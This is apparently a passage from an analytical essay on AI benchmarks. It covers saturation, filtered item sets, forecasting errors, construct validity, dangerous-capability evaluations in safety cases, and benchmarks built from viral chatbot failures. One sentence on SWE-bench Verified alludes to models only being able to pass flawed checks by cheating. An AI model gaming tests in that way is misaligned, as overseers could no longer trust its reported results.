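The first scores were all low because of how the items were selected. If designers keep only the items that current models fail, those models will score near zero, however easy the items are otherwise. Lin and colleagues filtered most of TruthfulQA this way, and Humanity's Last Exam used a stricter filter. Open problems are filtered similarly without anyone planning it, because people have already tried AI on many of them and any that it solved are no longer open.

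When designers keep only the questions that a current model fails, the next model's score depends on how much its failures overlap with the current model's. For example, if the current model solves 600 of 1,000 questions, the designers keep the other 400. A new model might solve 800 of the original 1,000. If it works much like the current model and all 200 of its failures are among the 400 kept questions, it will score 50%. If it works differently and its failures are spread evenly over the original questions, only 80 of them will be among the 400, and it will score 80%. The designers can't tell in advance which will happen, because the current model scores zero on the kept questions in both cases.

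A single failure doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. Epoch AI reported that GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems through its web app and six through Epoch's usual set-up, but eight different problems in total. Each run missed two problems that the other solved.

Filtering out the questions a model answers correctly also concentrates mistakes in the answer key. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 questions have a wrong answer in the key, and no model ever matches a wrong answer. If the current model solves 80% of the 950 sound questions, the filter keeps 190 of them and all 50 faulty ones, so 21% of the benchmark is faulty. If the model solves 96% of the sound questions, the filter keeps only 38 of them, and the faulty share rises to 57%. Careful checking becomes more important as models improve, but also harder, because fewer people can check the questions that remain.

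In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflict with published evidence. It plausibly, and only partly, blamed the rule that leading models had to fail each question, which encouraged contributors to write convoluted questions.

### Reasoning models and coding agents

Reasoning models and coding agents did most to upset the designers' estimates. Burnham recalls that reasoning models saturated some supposedly hard maths benchmarks as soon as they arrived in 2024, while GPQA lasted another year. Coding agents, which write, run and correct programs over many steps, had a similar effect about a year later.

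He attributes both to the way developers now train models on problems whose answers a program can check, and let them use much more computation on each question. Models can also hand part of the work to other software. When asked for the seventh digit of 23/145, an early ChatGPT would in effect guess, with a one-in-ten chance of being right, whereas a current model runs a calculation.

These changes particularly hurt benchmark designers, who also prefer answers that a program can check. Such tasks are easy to score, and developers can produce similar ones in bulk for training. Developers can therefore give models the most training on the kind of question that best suits a static benchmark. Tasks scored by people are not always harder for models, though. Human graders score both GDPval, a set of self-contained office tasks, and the Remote Labor Index, which consists of real freelance jobs.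 When Burnham compared them in early 2026, GDPval was close to saturation, but models failed most of the freelance jobs badly, in one case submitting an unrecognisable blob instead of the Superman logo.

Epoch and the testing organisation METR tried to allow for fast progress when they designed MirrorCode. The model has to rebuild an existing program so that the new version behaves identically. It receives the documentation and a copy of the program that it can run, but not the source code. Designers can raise the difficulty by choosing larger programs, from utilities of a few dozen lines up to, in principle, the largest software projects, which have tens of millions.

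Tom Adamczewski, the main developer of MirrorCode, expected the benchmark to be very hard for AI, but models had saturated many of the early tasks before its release. The hardest task that models could definitely do was to rebuild a converter for Markdown, a simple text format. The original program has about 16,000 lines of code, and he guesses that rebuilding it would take an experienced engineer several weeks without AI. Models had made progress on programs of about 100,000 lines but had not finished them, and Adamczewski thought they probably could with a larger token budget.

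He attributes this to how precisely the tasks are specified. A model can compare its program with the original any number of times, so it can always find what is still wrong and keep working for hundreds of millions of tokens. Larger programs will keep MirrorCode useful for longer than a fixed set of small ones. Even so, Adamczewski would not predict when models will saturate it.

### Forecasts of benchmark scores

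Outside forecasters also tended to underestimate progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of predictions, including his own. He had joined a forecasting panel in August 2025, and his forecasts for two benchmarks were higher than most. He expected the best FrontierMath score to reach 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, but models reached 53% a year earlier.

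Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he assumed that it would slow partway back to the older trend. He also thought in percentage points. On a benchmark where scores double at regular intervals, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Starting from 2%, adding two points per interval predicts a score of 12% after five intervals, but doubling each time gives 64%.

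Scores can't keep doubling as they approach 100%, so odds, the ratio of correct to incorrect answers, are a more natural measure. On FrontierMath, the odds rose from about 0.02 at launch, when the score was 2%, to 0.67 at the end of 2025, when it was 40%. That is five doublings in a little over a year. The odds then doubled another four and a half times in nine months, reaching about 16 at a score of 94%. Epoch's repairs account for some of the second rise. The jump from 40% to 94% looks less like a break with the past in odds than it does in percentage points.

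Some forecasters predicted progress on FrontierMath accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviewed a survey in which the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, and models achieved 40.7%. The same forecasters were 20 points too low on Cybench, a hacking test, and about 13 points too low on OSWorld, which tests simple computer use. They were forecasting only one year ahead, and the launch of o3 had already raised the best FrontierMath score to 24%. Their success on FrontierMath suggests that people can sometimes predict next year's score once a new kind of model has appeared. Benchmark designers have a harder job because they must choose items before that happens.

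### An index that keeps changing its tests

If individual benchmarks quickly stop being useful, an evaluator can keep replacing them. Artificial Analysis does this with its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of scores on several tests. The fifth version, dated 27 October 2026, added two tests, upgraded three and removed three. Only four were unchanged from the fourth version, which had come out in January. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists GPQA Diamond, the original Humanity's Last Exam and MMLU-Pro among the retired tests.

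One of the upgrades removes easy questions. CritPt v2 has 70 research-level physics questions. Seven leading models solved 30 of them in all five attempts, so the index uses only the other 40. GPT-6 Astra scores 72% on these and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 61%. If both models still solve all the discarded questions, they would score about 84% and 78% on the full set, so removing those questions widens the gap between them from about 6 points to 11.

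Such changes make the index better at separating current models but worse at showing progress. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 in September (Artificial Analysis, *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra*, 2026) and 57 under the new version. The best model's lead over the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download now or soon) grew from 3 points to 12. A graph joining the two versions would make the leading models appear to get worse and the open models appear to fall far behind within weeks. On the day it released the new version, Artificial Analysis also launched a separate Progress Index to track models over time on a single scale.

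### Using benchmarks to rule out danger

A saturated benchmark is a nuisance for someone choosing between two models, but it matters more to developers who use low scores as evidence of safety. Under their policies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind justify releasing a model partly by arguing that it lacks certain dangerous abilities. If a model fails tasks that are easier than a dangerous task, it probably can't do the dangerous task either, provided that the testers made a serious effort to get its best performance. When models start to pass the easier tasks, developers can no longer make this argument. The high scores don't prove that the models are dangerous, because the dangerous task may still be much harder.

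With earlier models, Anthropic could use test scores to rule out the abilities that would require its next level of safeguards, known as ASL-4. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of those tests in early 2026, so Anthropic instead surveyed 16 of its own researchers about whether the model could fully automate the job of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, and they said no. Their opinion is useful evidence because they knew the work and had used the model. But outsiders can't repeat the survey as they could a test, and the respondents worked for the company that wanted to release the model.

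Hacking benchmarks have had the same trouble. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that his company's AI agents had surpassed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, and that by the end of 2025 the company considered these benchmarks useless. He said they covered only the most basic skills and were far from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. So scores on them couldn't establish whether a model was safe or dangerous.

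A METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity in early 2026, thought it likely that if progress continued at the same rate, no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous abilities by mid-2027. METR's own set of long tasks was already running out of ones that the best models could not do. Harder tests cost more, partly because people have to attempt the tasks for comparison. Two attempts at each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. The tests also take months to build, and models may saturate them before they are finished.

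Burnham answered similar worries on Epoch's podcast by saying that a task can become a benchmark if someone wants it done and still can't get a model to do it after half a day of trying. He recommends publishing a few difficult items early to see whether models can already solve them, before spending months on the rest. He doesn't consider a benchmark a failure even if it is saturated on release, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a number. Adamczewski added that the higher cost is acceptable as long as people need the information more, and that AI already speeds up building benchmarks, by roughly a factor of two, he guessed.

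Burnham is probably right that evaluators will not run out of tasks that models fail, such as the freelance jobs and the Erdős problems. But this doesn't fully answer the METR researcher's concern, because a safety case needs failures that suggest a model can't do something dangerous. A model that can't draw the Superman logo may still be able to break into a company's network, and one that scores 3% on open problems in mathematics may be able to do an entry-level researcher's job. The useful tasks are harder than those models can already do but easier than the dangerous ones. That range shrinks as models improve, and disappears once they can do the dangerous tasks.

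## Surveys of how and why benchmarks saturate

Some benchmarks became well known because models beat them sooner than expected, so their histories can't show how common saturation is or which design choices delay it. Akhtar and colleagues studied both questions in a sample of 60 benchmarks. They calculated how tightly the best scores on each one clustered, then compared the benchmarks by age, size, format and other properties.

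Akhtar and colleagues started from the 190 benchmarks used in 61 reports that major developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, published about their models between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept the text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring rules and a usable leaderboard, then added others to fill gaps, such as a shortage of multilingual tests. The sample therefore consists mostly of tests that developers chose to publicise. It leaves out the many benchmarks that hardly anyone used, and even BIG-Bench, which lacked adequate leaderboard data.

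### The saturation index

The index compares the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, with the gap that chance might produce. It takes three steps:

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n^α]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

index = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the gap, and n is the number of questions. R is the gap measured in standard errors. The last step turns R into a number that is 1 when the two scores are equal and approaches 0 as they move apart. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very high at 0.9 or above, high from 0.7, moderate from 0.3, low from 0.01, and very low below that.

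The exponent α controls how much credit a benchmark gets for having many questions. The ordinary formula for a standard error has α = 1. Akhtar and colleagues use 0.5, which replaces n with its square root, because they did not want test size to dominate the result. Suppose the best model scores 94% and the fifth-best scores 91% on a test with 198 questions:

| | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of questions | 14 | 198 |
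| Standard error of the gap | 9.9 points | 2.6 points |
| R | 0.30 | 1.14 |
| Index | 0.91 | 0.28 |
| Category | Very high | Low |

The same happens with real scores. The top five models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. These scores give an index of 0.92, but with α = 1 the index would be about 0.14.

A benchmark's category and any count of saturated benchmarks therefore depend heavily on α. With α = 0.5, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. The count would be smaller with α = 1, because a larger α lowers the index of every benchmark whose top scores differ.

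Neither α = 0.5 nor α = 1 is clearly right. On Humanity's Last Exam, 11.4 points separated the first model from the fifth. With 2,500 questions, that gap is nearly nine ordinary standard errors, far too large to be due to chance, but setting α to 0.5 reduces it to 1.2. Setting α to 1 can instead overstate the differences between models. If five equally good models differed only by independent chance errors, the best and worst scores would still be about 1.6 standard errors apart on average. That gap gives an index of 0.07, or "low" saturation, even though the test could not separate the models at all.

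### Saturation and stagnation

The index measures only how close together the top scores are, so it doesn't distinguish a saturated benchmark from a stagnated one, whose top scores have clustered below the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues rarely had a reliable estimate of a benchmark's ceiling, so they used the best score so far, which puts the leading model at the ceiling by definition.

The index measures how closely the top scores bunch together, so a benchmark can have a high index while its scores are well below the maximum. LiveBench's leading models score only about 79%, but they are within 1.1 points of each other, so its index (0.99) is higher than that of MATH-500. A better model could still pull ahead. Akhtar and colleagues' conference slides give an example of such a recovery in the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles on which models had clustered until a new kind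 of model arrived. The formula even gives a slightly higher index when scores stall near 50%, because chance variation is largest there. On 198 questions, a three-point gap gives 0.91 for scores of 94% and 91%, but 0.97 for scores of 51.5% and 48.5%. The top scores on the 29 benchmarks have therefore bunched together, but some of these benchmarks may have plenty of room left.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, measure how much room for improvement a benchmark leaves separately from how well it tells models apart. They collected scores on 158 benchmarks from the technical reports of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. Their measure of remaining room depends mostly on the average score, with stronger models counting for more. Tau2-bench Telecom, which tests customer-service agents, gets 0.90 out of 1 for telling models apart but only 0.11 for remaining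 room, because models' scores on it are high on average but still spread out.

A weakness of their method is that it counts two models as different whenever their scores differ by more than 2% of the observed range, however few questions the test has. On a 30-question test with scores from 60% to 100%, the threshold would be 0.8 points, but each question is worth 3.3 points, so one lucky guess could make two equally capable models count as different.

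How many benchmarks look saturated also depends on which models are compared. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found only four saturated, judging by the gap between the best model and the median one. Their models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and a test that can't separate the five best models may still separate a large model from a small one. Someone choosing a small model to run on a phone can therefore get useful information from a benchmark that the leading developers have abandoned.

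### Age, size and design

Akhtar and colleagues tested six hypotheses about what makes a benchmark saturate.

| Hypothesis | Benchmarks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public test sets saturate faster than private ones | 56 public, 4 private | No clear difference |
| English-only tests saturate faster than multilingual ones | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | Multilingual tests less saturated, but 16 months younger on average |
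| Tests written by people last longer than synthetic ones | Expert, crowdsourced and synthetic | Expert tests promising, but the groups differ in age |
| Closed answers, such as multiple choice, saturate faster than open-ended ones | 28 closed, 31 open-ended | No clear difference |
| Older and more widely used tests saturate faster | All 60 | Weak trend with age, and none with use once age is taken into account |
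| Tests built from templates saturate faster | 14 templated, 46 not | No clear difference |

When Akhtar and colleagues put all the benchmark properties into one statistical model, age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Age alone shows only a weak trend. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It is arguably more striking that so many of the newest benchmarks had already lost most of their power to separate the leading models.

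The finding about test size comes partly from the index's formula. The standard error shrinks as the number of questions grows, so the same two scores produce a lower index on a longer test. Scores of 94% and 91% give 0.91 on 198 questions, 0.75 on 2,000 and 0.52 on 10,000. Longer tests can detect smaller differences, so the advice to write more questions is sound, but the correlation adds little evidence for it. The formula's dependence on test size also helps to explain why the statistical model accounts for 88% of the variation in the index. With only 60 benchmarks and so many properties, the model may also be fitting some noise.

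Akhtar and colleagues think a benchmark's age matters because developers keep optimising their models for the same fixed target. That is plausible, but models in general have also had more time to improve since an older benchmark was released. Old benchmarks would be more saturated under either explanation, so a snapshot of 60 leaderboards can't separate the two. A better test would be to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty. If models did much worse on them, this would suggest that the models had adapted to the old questions.

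The evidence on private test sets is even more limited, because the study includes only four private benchmarks. If half of all public benchmarks were saturated and keeping questions secret cut this to a quarter, two or more of four private benchmarks would still be saturated 26% of the time. A sample this small could therefore easily miss a large benefit. The slides list protection from private test sets among the myths that the study refutes, but four benchmarks are too few to refute it.

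A better reason to doubt that secrecy prevents saturation is that it stops models from memorising the answers but not from learning to solve the problems. Epoch AI kept nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier private, and models still saturated it in little more than a year. Keeping some questions private is still worthwhile because it can make a high score more believable.

The most encouraging result for designers is that expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age. But the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, and the synthetic ones were too recent to judge. Akhtar and colleagues also list BIG-Bench Hard among the expert-curated benchmarks that had resisted saturation, which is doubtful because the leading models had near-perfect scores on many of its tasks by early 2025.

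An index built on leaderboards can miss such changes when the leaderboards are out of date. Developers often stop reporting scores on older tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that MMLU and MATH-500 are missing from the reports for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. The top five models on an older test's leaderboard may therefore be last year's. A missing score doesn't prove saturation, because a developer may leave out a test to save money or to avoid an unflattering comparison.

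### Why scores cluster

When the top scores on a benchmark are close together, the models may have mastered the task, or the test may be too crude to show how they differ. Akhtar and colleagues welcome saturation as progress when it reflects mastery, but their index can't distinguish this from saturation caused by a crude test. They mention SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, as a case where the test was flawed. OpenAI found that many of the tasks models often failed had checks that rejected working solutions, so even better models could not have earned those points without cheating.

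The scoring rule can also hide differences between correct answers. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SEAL*, took eight strong models with nearly equal scores on each of four benchmarks and had a language model compare their answers in more detail. The checklist for these comparisons became more specific as weaker answers dropped out. One programming task called for a function that accepts only integers. Its checklist began with a general item about details of the specification and later included a check that the program would reject 3.0.

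When the judge compared every pair of answers, its ranking of the models often differed from the original one. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones, was 0.79 on MMLU. It was −0.57 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, where models with lower accuracy tended to rank higher. The answers clearly differed in ways the judge could detect, but nobody has shown that its rankings are more accurate. If two models both solve a maths problem, the judge's choice may depend only on which explanation is longer or tidier. Chen and colleagues point out that spreading the scores out doesn't make a ranking valid.

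A third possibility is that the task itself has no single right answer. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a task's reliability ceiling as the share of uncertainty about the desired answer that the prompt removes:

R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y)

Here X is the prompt and Y is the desired answer, with information and entropy measured in bits as before. (R* is unrelated to the R in the saturation index.) Suppose a user might want any of eight equally likely poems, which is 3 bits of uncertainty. If the prompt narrows them down to two, it removes 2 of those bits, so the ceiling is 2/3. The user could raise the ceiling by describing the poem more fully. But if the remaining choice is a matter of taste that nobody could specify, no model, however large, can close the gap between 2/3 and 1.

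Majumdar used Akhtar and colleagues' index to look for such limits. Maths benchmarks with high saturation all had near-perfect top scores. Most writing benchmarks also had high saturation, but their top scores were well below the maximum, as Majumdar's theory predicts. But the graders may simply be unreliable, which would produce the same pattern because a model can't consistently please a judge whose ratings are partly random. Akhtar and colleagues also warn that their standard error suits tests that report a share of correct answers, so scores from a judge need a different calculation.

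### Whether benchmarks measure what their authors intend

A benchmark may separate models perfectly but measure the wrong skill. Construct validity, a term from psychology, is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that had introduced benchmarks at leading conferences. Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 27% relied at least partly on data that was convenient to obtain.

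Bean and colleagues use AIME, an American school mathematics competition that bans calculators, to illustrate the danger of convenient data. Its problems use numbers chosen to be easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on them is weak evidence of how it would do on similar problems with awkward numbers. The review itself involved judgement, and when a second reviewer checked 46 of the papers, agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The exact percentages are therefore less certain than the general picture.

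Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. In an earlier review, from 2024, Reuel and colleagues scored 24 benchmarks against 46 good practices and found that most did not report statistical significance. They also suggested that a benchmark should reliably detect a one-point improvement. Telling 90% from 91% at the usual 95% confidence level would take about 6,600 questions if the two results were independent. Few benchmarks are that long, so many of the one-point leads that developers advertise may be due to chance.

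Desai and colleagues checked the validity of benchmarks by comparing how they rank the same models. If two benchmarks both measure bias, a model that does well on one should usually do well on the other. Safety benchmarks often failed this check. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as much as they agreed with each other, though the two kinds are meant to measure different things. The scoring format predicted agreement better than the subject did. Benchmarks that used a language model as judge tended to rank models similarly, whatever their subject.

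Desai and colleagues' clearest example is BBQ, a test of social bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that the question can't be answered. A model might say "John" because of a stereotype, or because it reasons badly about the passage. They found that accuracy on BBQ agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Companies often report BBQ as their only measure of bias when they release a model. If every leading model reached 99% on BBQ, a reader might conclude that the bias problem was solved, when the models had mainly improved at reading comprehension.

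The correlations can't establish what each benchmark measures. "Safety" and "bias" cover many different things, so two valid tests of bias may give different results. General ability may also raise scores on almost everything, which would make knowledge and reasoning scores correlate even if the two abilities are distinct. The case is stronger for BBQ because its questions also support the statistical result.

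### What practitioners do with the scores

The harm from saturation depends on what people use the scores for. In September 2024, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States for *More than Marketing* (2024). The participants, who included academics, policy analysts and product developers, had either used benchmarks in their work or decided against it. The sample is small, and the researchers found some participants through recommendations, so the interviews can show how people use benchmarks but not how common each use is.

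The academics were mostly content to measure research progress with public benchmarks. People in product and policy roles used them to compare models but often found them inadequate for a final decision, because the questions were too different from the work they wanted a model to do. They could reject a model because of a low score, but they needed more than a high score to deploy one.

A saturated benchmark can still serve as this kind of minimum requirement. If every leading model scores about 95%, a new one that scores 60% probably has a serious problem, or someone has set up the test incorrectly. But it is useless for choosing between the leading models. Several people Hardy and colleagues interviewed had built their own tests for such decisions, based on the tasks they needed a model to perform.

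## Failures that users post in public and the benchmarks made from them

Researchers have based several benchmarks on mistakes that users noticed first. Someone posts a screenshot of a chatbot getting an easy question wrong. Other people try the question, and variations of it, on other models, and eventually somebody suggests what the failures have in common. Researchers can then generate hundreds or thousands of questions of the same kind and score models on them.

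### Early collections

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, published a well-known list of GPT-3's failures in 2020. In one of their prompts, a thirsty person with a cold accidentally pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks it and dies.

Ali Borji's *A Categorical Archive of ChatGPT Failures* came out in February 2023, about two months after the chatbot's launch. Borji sorted examples, many from social media, into eleven categories, such as reasoning, arithmetic, coding and bias. The archive was useful as a list of things to check, but it had no fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, so evaluators can't score later models on it.

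Sean Williams and James Huckle wrote 30 short questions that most adults can answer and scored models on them in *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong* (2024). One question is how best to race six horses to find the fastest. The answer is to race all six together. But the question resembles a famous puzzle in which only five horses can run at once, so a model that follows the puzzle will propose a series of heats. The best model at the time scored below 40%, while people averaged 86%.

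A gap that large is convincing even with 30 questions, but a difference of a few points between models is not, because a score near 40% has a standard error of up to nine points. The questions and answers have also been public since 2024, so a newer model's high score could come from better reasoning or from training on them.

### Counting the letters in "strawberry"

In 2024, users found that most chatbots counted two r's in "strawberry" instead of three. By the end of the year, *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) listed the question among the "now-classic" ways to trick a model. It also gave a workaround, which is to ask for the word's letters in order and then ask how many r's are in the list. Users tried other words too, asking for example how many n's are in "mayonnaise".

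The usual explanation is that models receive text as tokens, not letters. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (Fu, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4o splits "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry". The model receives a number for each piece and has to learn from its training data which letters that number stands for. This explanation turned a joke about one word into a testable claim about words in general.

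*LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) cites a post about "strawberry" by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as its motivation. It used 500 random words and four kinds of question, including how often a letter appears and how long the word is. Fu and colleagues had eight models count every letter in each of 10,000 words. The best model, GPT-4o, got 17% of the words wrong, and most of the others got more than half wrong. This test is harder than the original question about one letter, because a single miscounted letter makes the whole word wrong. For example, a model that counts each letter correctly 97.4% of the time, independently of the others, will get only 0.974⁷ ≈ 83% of words with seven different letters right.

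In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2025) asked models about one letter at a time. They filled question templates with strings of four to ten characters and used a program to compute the correct answers. GPT-4o was right 89% of the time, and the average for seven models was 77%. This was the easiest of four tasks. The average was only 32% when models had to give the position of a letter's last occurrence, such as the last "n" in "cinnamon". The famous question had led researchers to a wider weakness and was one of the milder cases of it.

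Testing models on many generated items also showed patterns in their errors that a screenshot of one wrong answer could not. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), several open models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Gemma and Qwen models each repeated one answer for most questions, usually 1, whereas the LLaMA models spread their answers almost evenly over the possible counts.

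The studies disagree about how much of the problem comes from tokens. Fu and colleagues found that errors were almost unrelated to how common a word was, and correlated more strongly with repeated letters (0.45 to 0.72, depending on the model) than with the number of tokens (0.14 to 0.30). Uzan and Pinter also found only a weak link between tokens and counting, but models made more mistakes about a letter's position when the letter was inside a long token.

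*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) compared English words with random strings, usually of the same length. Tokenizers split random strings into smaller pieces than English words, because they keep only common sequences whole. Only 25 of the 197 comparisons showed a clear difference, and random strings were easier for models in 23 of them. This result is hard to explain by familiarity, since English words are more familiar to models, but it is consistent with the idea that letters are harder to identify inside long tokens.

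The most direct evidence that models miscount letters partly because they lack spelling information comes from *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026). The researchers trained two versions of a small model on the same text, but gave one of them each token's spelling as well as the token. Accuracy at counting letters was 27.4% for that version and 12.6% for the other, so a model can still be bad at counting letters when it has their spelling.

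### Walking to the car wash

On 15 February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and asked whether he should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four told him to walk, which would leave the car at home. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) recounts that the post drew 943 comments on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and that Ryan Allen then published a set of tests based on it.

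Within four days, the software company Opper had tried the question on 53 models. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, reports that 11 of them answered "drive" on the first attempt. Opper then ran each model ten more times. Five were right every time, 15 were right sometimes, and 33 were never right.

Perplexity's Sonar, one of the models that passed the first time, argued that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the ten later runs it made the same argument but concluded every time that the user should walk. Opper also had a polling company put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% said "drive". The other 28.5% made the same mistake as the models, though they were choosing between two buttons and had little reason to think hard.

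Even this question was hard to score. Jo's first scoring program searched for the words "walk" and "drive", but answers often discussed both, so the program marked them as ambiguous and every version of the prompt scored zero. Jo replaced it with a program that searched for phrases such as "should drive".

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, described the pattern behind the failure, in which an obvious cue (the short distance) suggests one answer but an unstated requirement (the car has to be there) calls for another. They wrote more everyday questions with this structure, such as one about a nearby pharmacy that can't fill the prescription. Across 14 models, the average score was 84% on the questions where the requirement applied, and 61.5% on those where an object had to be at the destination, as the car does.

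Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) used a similar idea in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, and models scored much lower. In each of their 1,145 questions, the user plans something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and gives numbers that invite a calculation. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 55% of the time, and eight scored below 30%. On 44% of the questions, GLM-5.1 pointed out the problem but then went along with the plan.

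These scores are lower partly because Wu and colleagues had language models rewrite each question until it fooled a strong model, and kept only the versions that did. The same kind of filter gave TruthfulQA and Humanity's Last Exam their low first scores. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the results can't show how often such mistakes happen in everyday use.

### ECHO

Ge, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Constantly Improving Image Models Need Constantly Improving Benchmarks*, automated most of the work of turning posts into benchmarks. Their system, ECHO, is for image generators rather than language models. They tried it on Twitter/X posts about 4o Image Gen, which OpenAI released that year. Users had quickly found uses for it that existing benchmarks didn't cover, such as translating the label on a product or making a receipt that adds up to a given total. Older benchmarks contained simpler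 requests, such as adding fireworks to the sky.

ECHO starts with a keyword search. General terms such as "openai" found mostly relevant posts in the first two weeks after the release but fewer relevant ones later, so Ge and colleagues used different keywords for the two periods. The search produced 68,000 posts. A language model then rated the relevance of each on a five-point scale, and about 32,000 (47%) passed. Users often put the prompt in a reply, so ECHO also follows the conversation around each post, which added 19,000 more.

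A language model then extracts the prompt from each conversation, along with comments on the result such as "didn't work", and grades the quality of the example. A second model, which can process images, identifies which images the user supplied and which the generator made, and recovers prompts from screenshots. About 20% of the examples were good enough for a benchmark. Ge and colleagues checked a random sample of these by hand, which left 710 prompts with an image to edit and 848 with only text.

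On ECHO's 710 editing prompts, the relative gap between 4o Image Gen and a leading open model was 3.2 times as large as on GEdit, an earlier benchmark. Ge and colleagues take this as a sign that ECHO is better at distinguishing between models. But all the prompts came from posts about 4o Image Gen, and they admit that users are more likely to post its successes than its failures. Suppose two generators are equally good, each handling a different half of all requests well. If users of the first generator post only their successes, a benchmark made from those posts will favour that generator.

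The scoring is another weak point. Three models compared images in pairs, and the majority decided which was better. To check the judges, Ge and colleagues had five people rank the outputs for 200 prompts. The best judge's rankings had a correlation of only 0.117 with theirs. If there are no ties, the judge and the people ordered two images the same way about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The people agreed with one another only moderately, so some of the disagreement between them and the judge may be a matter of taste.

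ECHO produced more solid results from users' complaints. People had said that 4o Image Gen gave pictures a yellow tint and changed faces that it was supposed to preserve. To measure both faults, Ge and colleagues compared the colours of each picture before and after editing, and used face recognition software to compare the faces. 4o Image Gen had the largest colour shift of the models they tested, and it also changed faces a lot. These results confirmed both complaints, and anyone can now use the same measurements to check a new model for these faults.

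### What a collection of posts leaves out

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from posted screenshots, because people rarely post the attempts that went well. If 1,000 people ask a model a question it answers correctly 99% of the time, about ten will see a wrong answer, and any screenshots they post will look just like those from a model that is always wrong.

People also post failures because they are entertaining. A chatbot that can't count three r's is funnier than one that misplaces the last "n" in "cinnamon", although the models in Uzan and Pinter's study were much worse at locating letters than at counting them. Failures that only an expert would notice, or that look like ordinary competent answers, are even less likely to spread.

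Many screenshots don't show the exact model and its settings, which can decide the result. In Opper's test, the version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering was right eight times out of ten, and the version that doesn't was never right. The system prompt, the text that a company puts before the user's message, can also affect the result, and people who use a chatbot through an app usually can't see it. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the car wash question right in all 20 trials when it was given a short instruction on how to reason, but in no more than six of 20 when the same instruction was part of a longer system prompt.

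Companies can change a model, its system prompt or its default settings without telling anyone. Someone who retries a prompt that once failed and gets a correct answer can't tell what has changed, or whether anything has. GPT-5.2 answered "walk" in all ten of Opper's repeated runs in February 2026. In *I want to wash my car*, Opper's later poll of six models, it answered "drive" and gave the right reason. OpenAI may have fixed the model, or the poll may have used different settings.

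Chance is another possible explanation. A model that is right 15% of the time has about a one in five chance of failing ten times in a row, and it will sometimes get the next attempt right. In the same poll, GLM-5 wrongly answered "walk", although it had been right eight times out of ten in the earlier test.

### The "hidden vocabulary" of DALL·E 2

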